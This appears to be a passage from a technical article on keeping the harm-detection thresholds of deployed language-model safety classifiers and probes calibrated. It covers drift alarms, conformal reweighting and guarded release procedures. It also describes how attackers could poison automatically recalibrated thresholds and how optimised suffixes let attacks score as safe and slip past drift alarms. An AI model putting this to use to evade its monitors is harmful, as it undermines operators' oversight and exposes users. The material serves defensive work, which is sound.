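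Attackers can also study an update rule. Kloft and Laskov apply Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a security measure should not depend on keeping its workings secret. They assume the attacker knows how the detector updates and can estimate its current state by observing similar traffic. An attacker who knows that a threshold follows the top 1% of recent scores can estimate its value and also knows how to raise it. Automatic recalibration therefore lets attackers move the threshold and doesn't stop them from estimating it.

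| | Frozen numbers | Reviewed releases | Automatic updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do | Search for prompts that get past the rule | The same, and try to contaminate the sample | The same, and change the numbers directly |
| What contamination requires | Access to the data before launch | Enough of the sample, and prompts that reviewers fail to recognise | Enough of the recent traffic |
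| How long a success lasts | Until the operator changes the rule | Until the next release or a withdrawal | Until the contaminated inputs lose their weight |
| Who can benefit | Anyone who learns the working method | Anyone whose prompts the new numbers let through | Anyone whose prompts the new numbers let through |

Reviewed releases are much harder to manipulate than automatic updates. The attacker doesn't know which prompts staff will sample, and reviewers are likely to read any prompt that scores high enough to distort a strict threshold. Sampling one prompt per account makes contamination harder still, because the attacker then has to control a share of the accounts instead of just submitting a share of the prompts.

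The consequences of a successful attack also differ. To get past a frozen threshold, an attacker must word a prompt so that it scores low. Attackers can share that wording, but plainly worded harmful requests still trigger the alarm. If someone pushes an automatically recalibrated threshold above nearly every score, even those plain requests pass, including ones from people who know nothing about the attack.

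## Detecting a lapsed calibration and updating it safely

Reviewed releases only help if staff can tell when the old calibration no longer fits and can check a new one before users depend on it. Labels showing which prompts were harmful would make both tasks easy, but in live traffic they often arrive late or never. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that operators therefore track changes in the data, although detecting a change doesn't show how it affects the model.

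### An alarm for changed scores

An operator can keep the scores of a reference sample and compare them with the latest scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures the largest gap between the two:

D = max over s of | F_recent(s) − F_ref(s) |

F_recent(s) is the share of recent scores at or below s, and F_ref(s) is the same share in the reference sample. If 90% of the reference scores but only 70% of the recent ones are at or below some value, D is at least 0.2. The reference sample stays frozen because one updated with recent traffic would shift along with slow drift and hide it.

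In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested this alarm on two small text classifiers (DeBERTa and Text-Moderation) and two language models (Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma). All four classifiers take text as input, but the alarm needs only their scores, so it could monitor a probe in the same way.

Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 shifted ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests or published jailbreaks. The first 100 or 200 scores served as the reference, and the alarm compared them with an equally long window of recent scores. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, noted the largest D in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

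In 694 of 800 runs (86.8%), the alarm sounded only after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The alarm eventually sounded in every shifted stream, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. Delays varied by classifier and shift, from about 24 prompts for DeBERTa on published jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on prompts that mixed languages.

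These streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which is much easier to detect than most real changes. In the made-up bell curves, a rise in attacks from 1% to 10% of traffic gives a D of 0.08. With 100 recent scores, chance alone typically produces a D that large. If harmless scores rise by 0.5 instead, D is about 0.20, so the alarm would respond more strongly to this drift than to a tenfold increase in attacks.

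Leong's simulations support the same conclusion. When shifted prompts made up a constant share of the stream, the alarm detected the change in at least 80% of runs only if that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, managed this at 4% but took about 930 prompts. Its false alarm rate on varied traffic is unclear, because it was nearly 100% in one run and 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment.

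Mixed traffic also made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm misfire more often. When Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and long conversations, and scored them with DeBERTa, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm's threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. Like the detector's threshold, the alarm's needs calibrating on realistic traffic.

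### Changed scores and lost accuracy

The alarm detects changes in scores rather than losses of accuracy, so it can miss a successful attack that makes the scores look normal. Leong took 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool DeBERTa and added them to streams of ordinary prompts. DeBERTa scored most of them at about 0.01, as it would harmless text, and its alarm detected the attack in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard gave the same prompts high scores, and its alarm sounded in 14 of 40 runs.

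Comparing two detectors prompt by prompt worked better. In a larger test, DeBERTa scored 49 attacked prompts as safe. Large disagreements with Llama Guard exposed 37 of them, and disagreements with Text-Moderation exposed 46. An attacker who can optimise against both detectors is harder to catch. In a separate experiment with two related versions of DeBERTa, such an attacker fooled both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe.

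Other methods try to estimate harm directly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's performance has dropped too far, so a shift that leaves performance intact should not trigger an alarm. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) does something similar without labels, for models that keep updating themselves. However, it relies on a substitute for the true error, and an operator needs labelled data to check that the substitute is suitable. According to the paper, its alarm may also come too late where delay is much worse than a false alarm.

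None of this specifies what staff should do next. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same criticism of several recent methods for separating harmful shifts from benign ones, which include no procedure for responding to the shifts they detect.

Staff should therefore investigate an alarm before updating anything. Leest and colleagues distinguish changes in the population from faults in the pipeline that prepares a model's inputs. For an activation intervention, staff can rerun the original calibration prompts, as they would after a model update. If the scores have changed, a change in the system at least partly caused the alarm. If they haven't, the cause is a change in what users are sending, and reviewers have to read a sample of it.

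### Correcting automatically by reweighting

Leong also tested an automatic response based on conformal prediction, which turns a classifier's score into a set of plausible labels. For every labelled calibration example, the system computes how poorly the classifier's output fits the true label:

misfit = 1 − probability the classifier gave to the true label

It then finds the value that 90% of the calibration misfits stay below. For a new prompt, it keeps each label whose misfit is within that limit. If exactly one label remains, the system uses it. If both or neither remain, it abstains, and an operator could send the prompt to a second check. As long as new prompts resemble the calibration examples, the set of kept labels contains the true label at least 90% of the time, a share called coverage.

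When traffic changes, the system can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic:

weight of example x = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose Swahili prompts make up 1% of the calibration data and 10% of current traffic. The system recomputes the limit with a weight of 10 on each Swahili example and about 0.9 on every other example. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) explains that this correction is valid only if the weights are accurate and the chance that a given input is harmful has stayed the same.

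Nobody knows the true weights, so Leong estimated them by training a linear classifier to tell old activations from new ones. Examples that the classifier scored as typical of new traffic received high weights. To keep the weights stable, Leong limited them to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, this step failed without an error message. Llama Guard's activations have 4,096 dimensions and there were only a few hundred examples, so a linear classifier can nearly always separate the two groups perfectly, even if they differ only by chance. It then rates every old example as almost certainly old, and every weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights are all equal, the correction has almost no effect on the calibration data.

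Leong checked this explanation on Text-Moderation by randomly splitting one harmless sample into unequal "old" and "new" parts. Although the parts had no systematic difference, 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum.

Leong solved much of the problem by reducing the activations to 32 numbers before estimating the weights, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which activations vary most. On the published jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and with 128 they collapsed for both models.

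These gains may overstate how well the correction works. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the test broke the assumption that only the mix of inputs had changed. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained. A looser limit keeps both labels for more prompts, which raises coverage without making the classifier better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Leong also tested only one kind of shift when measuring the recovery from reducing the dimension.

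An operator could use the same weights to recompute a probe's 1% threshold from old harmless prompts, but would face the same collapse. Equal weights are normal when traffic hasn't changed, but just after a shift alarm they suggest that the estimate has failed.

### Learning from each mistake

Gibbs and Candès avoid estimating how traffic has changed. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts its limit after each labelled result:

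αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target error rate, αₜ is the rate the system currently uses to set its limit, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the true label fell outside the predicted set and 0 otherwise. The system lowers αₜ after a mistake, which makes its predicted sets larger, and raises αₜ slightly after a correct result.

Whatever happens to the data, the average error rate over T labelled inputs differs from α by at most

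(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T · γ)

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream, so a month with few errors can offset a week with many.

In tests on stock-market volatility, the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to the 90% target, while a fixed version's was sometimes far from it, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Share prices show each day what the volatility actually was, but in a chat service someone has to judge whether each prompt was harmful.

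For a probe with a 1% false-positive target, errₜ could be 1 when the system flags a confirmed harmless prompt and 0 when it lets one through. With the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each false alarm lowers αₜ by 0.00495 and each harmless prompt that passes raises it by 0.00005. Three consecutive false alarms would take αₜ from 0.01 to below zero, and the system would flag nothing until about 100 more confirmed harmless prompts had passed. A smaller step avoids this but adapts more slowly. Even with a step of 0.005, guaranteeing an average false-positive rate within 0.1 percentage points of the target would require about 199,000 labels.

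The labels also have to come from a random sample. If staff review only flagged prompts, every harmless prompt they find is a false alarm, so the rule keeps raising the threshold. Treating all traffic as harmless is no better, because attacks then raise the threshold too.

### How often to update

Recalibrating once on realistic traffic before launch takes the least work of any schedule. It corrects for the mismatch between curated prompts and real users' prompts, but not for anything that changes later.

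After launch, the operator can update on a fixed schedule or only when something seems wrong. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared these options on 1.35 million loans in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans issued before 2010, then tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. They counted each recalibration as 1 unit of cost and each retraining as 5. They measured instability as the average yearly change in AUROC plus the average yearly change in calibration error.

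| Schedule | AUROC | Calibration error | Instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift and performance call for it | 0.641 | 3.2% | 0.029 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration made the predicted probabilities more accurate on average than no updates did, but less stable. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new calibration partly fit peculiarities of the previous year. The triggered schedule gave about 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining at roughly a quarter of the cost. However, they chose its trigger levels using the same nine years, and the uncertainty ranges for instability overlap. Every schedule also relied on true outcomes, which are usually unavailable for a safety probe.

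### Continuous updating over long periods

When an image classifier keeps learning from its own predictions, small errors become training data for the next update, and eventually it may assign almost every image to a few classes. Researchers have tested this and call it model collapse.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested ways to prevent collapse on long streams in which one kind of image damage gradually replaces another. They compared ETA and ROID, two methods that continually update a network's weights. ETA has no protection against collapse, while ROID keeps mixing in some of the original weights. The table gives accuracy on the easiest and hardest streams.

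| Method | Easy streams | Hard streams |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA, never reset | 43.2% | 0.3% |
| ETA, full reset at fixed intervals | 49.5% | 9.8% |
| ETA, partial reset when collapse seems likely | 51.2% | 17.1% |
| ROID, never reset | 49.9% | 12.5% |
| ROID, full reset at fixed intervals | 49.7% | 15.4% |
| ROID, partial reset when collapse seems likely | 51.4% | 22.2% |

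On the hard streams, ETA without resets did worse than no adaptation. Restoring the original weights at fixed intervals prevented this. But when the damage changed at irregular times, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy on one set of hard streams from 16.5% to 16.0%, while resets triggered by risk raised it to 21.6%.

Lim and colleagues judge the risk by measuring how far predictions concentrate on a few classes, compared with a running average. That signal would be hard to use for a harm detector, because almost all of its predictions should be "harmless". A detector that has stopped catching attacks can therefore look the same as one that is receiving few attacks. Testing the detector on known harmful examples can distinguish the two cases.

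Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, examined another common safeguard, in which a second copy of the network, called the teacher, guides the training of the working copy. The teacher's weights usually change slowly because they are a moving average of the working copy's weights. On long streams, four methods of this kind ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted network in 21 of 40 cases. When the teacher's weights were frozen, this happened in 3 cases.

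The slowly updated teacher only delayed the problem, because it eventually picked up the errors of the copy it was guiding. But freezing the teacher sometimes lowered accuracy a lot. On one long stream of damaged images, a method called CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy with a slowly updated teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one, compared with 18.0% without adaptation.

Simple methods were often hard to beat. With batches of 64 images, the unadapted network averaged 36.4% across the five benchmarks that Sójka and colleagues used. Recomputing only the batch normalization statistics gave 46.4%, more than any of the four methods with a moving teacher (38.1% to 42.7%). A method that periodically restores the original weights had the best average, 53.3%.

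Comparisons on other benchmarks also favour caution about complicated methods:

- Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, compared methods that adapt image-and-text models to one image at a time. On ten datasets, an early method raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 57.8%, and none of six later ones did better. Gains in accuracy often made the models less trustworthy in other ways, such as how well their confidence matched their accuracy.
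- Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured how useful adaptation is when answers have to arrive on time. The method that won most often without time limits lost 211 of 240 comparisons with them.

Updating one threshold takes almost no computing time and can't damage a network's weights. But the threshold can still drift if the system updates it using its own past decisions, for example by recalibrating only on prompts it let through. The image results support comparing every update with a fixed original instead of only with the previous update.

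### Working through one guarded update

Suppose the threshold is 2.33 and the harmless scores have risen by 0.5. Staff want to restore the 1% false-positive rate without losing too much detection.

They begin by checking whether the threshold has really lapsed. Among 10,000 confirmed harmless prompts, a threshold with a true rate of 1% should flag 100, give or take

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

Anything from about 80 to 120 flags is therefore consistent with 1%. The lapsed threshold flags about 340, so its rate is clearly above 1%. A sample of 1,000 would also reveal an error this large, with 34 flags instead of 10 plus or minus 3. But it would be too small to set a new threshold accurately, because true rates from about 0.4% to 1.6% would be hard to tell apart. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many prompts.

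The calculation assumes independent prompts. If each account supplied ten similar prompts and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.2, the margin would grow from 10 to about 17. Staff should take one prompt per account and spread the sample over at least a week, since one topic may dominate an hour's traffic.

Confirming 10,000 prompts at a minute each would take 167 hours. Staff can instead label only the highest-scoring prompts, as Bashari and colleagues did. If the sample also contains 100 attacks, the top 500 prompts include about 78 of them and take about eight hours to read.

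After removing the attacks they find, staff set the new threshold at the 100th-highest score among the remaining prompts, about 2.83. They can't check the threshold on the same prompts, because it was chosen to flag about 100 of them. On a fresh sample of 10,000, they should expect 100 flags, give or take 14, since both samples vary.

Limiting the sample to one prompt per account doesn't stop a company or network with many accounts from dominating it. Suppose staff cap each such source at 20 of the 10,000 prompts. Even if all 20 prompts from one source scored extremely high and the reviewers missed them, the false-positive rate would fall only from 1% to 0.8%, and the threshold would rise by about 0.08. Five sources working together could still fill the top 1%, so the cap's effectiveness depends on the operator's ability to recognise connected accounts. For a steering scale, a median-based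 σ adds protection against a minority of extreme values.

Staff might limit changes to the threshold to 0.25 per release and 0.5 in total from the launch value. The threshold could then move to 2.58 in this release and, after another review, to 2.83 in the next. With only the per-release limit, ten steps of 0.25 would take the threshold to 4.83, where it would catch only 3% of the attacks that score around 3, compared with 57% at 2.83. Moving the threshold more than 0.5 from its launch value requires a new investigation and perhaps a new probe.

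**Checking each family of attacks.** Before releasing a new threshold, staff run a fixed set of harmful prompts through the current system and count how many from each family it catches at the old and new thresholds. They have to rerun the prompts because whatever changed the scores of harmless prompts may also have changed the scores of attacks.

### When false positives improve and one family gets through

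The example now has three families of attacks instead of a single group. Direct requests score around 4.5 and role-play jailbreaks around 3.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The third family uses one template, so its scores cluster around 2.6, with a standard deviation of only 0.15.

| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | Direct requests caught | Role-play caught | Template attacks caught |
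|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 (old) | 3.4% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| 2.58 (first step) | 1.9% | 97% | 82% | 55% |
| 2.83 (full correction) | 1.0% | 95% | 75% | 6% |

The update is a complete success when judged by its false-positive rate, but it also lets through nearly all the template attacks. An average over many families might hide much of that loss, as in the jailbreak study. Limiting the step wouldn't prevent the loss, since the first step already loses 41 percentage points.

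If staff had decided beforehand that no family may lose more than 10 points, they would have to reject both new thresholds. The highest threshold they could accept is about 2.43, which still flags 2.7% of harmless prompts.

A second classifier offers a better compromise. Staff can keep refusing prompts scoring above 2.83 and send those between 2.33 and 2.83 to the second classifier. About 2.4% of harmless prompts fall in that range. If the second classifier blocks 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless prompts, the whole system refuses about 1.05% of harmless prompts and catches 87% of template attacks. If the second classifier misses the same template, staff have to keep the old threshold or retrain the probe.

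The number of examples per family limits what this check can detect. With 20 examples, losing one changes the result by 5 points. With 200, a measured loss of 6 points has a margin of about 1.7 points. Even if the new threshold loses none of the 200, the true loss could be as high as 1.5%. The set also contains only known attacks, so staff should add new ones as they appear and keep the old ones for comparison.

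### Running both versions and going back

If an update passes these checks, staff can run the old and new thresholds side by side before the new one takes effect. Both thresholds apply to the same probe score, so the system only has to record the decision each would produce. The decisions differ only for prompts that score between the two thresholds.

In the earlier example with attacks around 3, a week with a million harmless prompts and 1,000 attacks would have about 24,000 prompts in that range, about 180 of them attacks. A reviewer who reads a random 300 of those 24,000 should expect to find two attacks but has about a 10% chance of finding none. Reading 1,000 should turn up seven or eight.

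Comparing steering scales or activation caps takes more work because these settings change the answer itself. Staff have to generate two answers to each prompt and compare them, using test prompts or a small share of traffic.

The operator should also keep the old threshold, along with the model version and system prompt it was measured on, and decide in advance when to restore it. For example, staff could return to the old version if a later sample of 10,000 harmless prompts produces more than 140 flags, or if any family loses more than 10 points. If the model changed in the same release, restoring only the threshold would apply it to activations from a model it was never measured on.

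### Which safeguards researchers have tested

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Comparing scores with a frozen reference | Leong tested it on four text classifiers, with artificial changes in traffic |
| Setting the alarm level on mixed traffic | Leong tested it on one classifier |
| Limiting each source's share | The effect on the threshold follows from arithmetic; the limit of 20 prompts is engineering judgement |
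| Limiting steps and total distance | Kloft and Laskov analysed a detector that moves in small steps, and Sójka and colleagues found that a fixed teacher usually prevents collapse; the limits of 0.25 and 0.5 are engineering judgement |
| Checking each family of attacks | The jailbreak study shows that averages can hide large losses, but it didn't test this check as a rule for releases |
| Running old and new versions side by side | Engineering judgement |
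| Returning to an earlier version | Lim and colleagues tested resets in image networks; the conditions for returning to an old threshold are engineering judgement |

No published experiment appears to test all these safeguards together on an activation intervention. Leong evaluated the alarm and the automatic correction, but only separately. An operator could test the full procedure by adding known attacks and harmless drift to recorded traffic, then counting the bad updates it accepts and the good ones it rejects.
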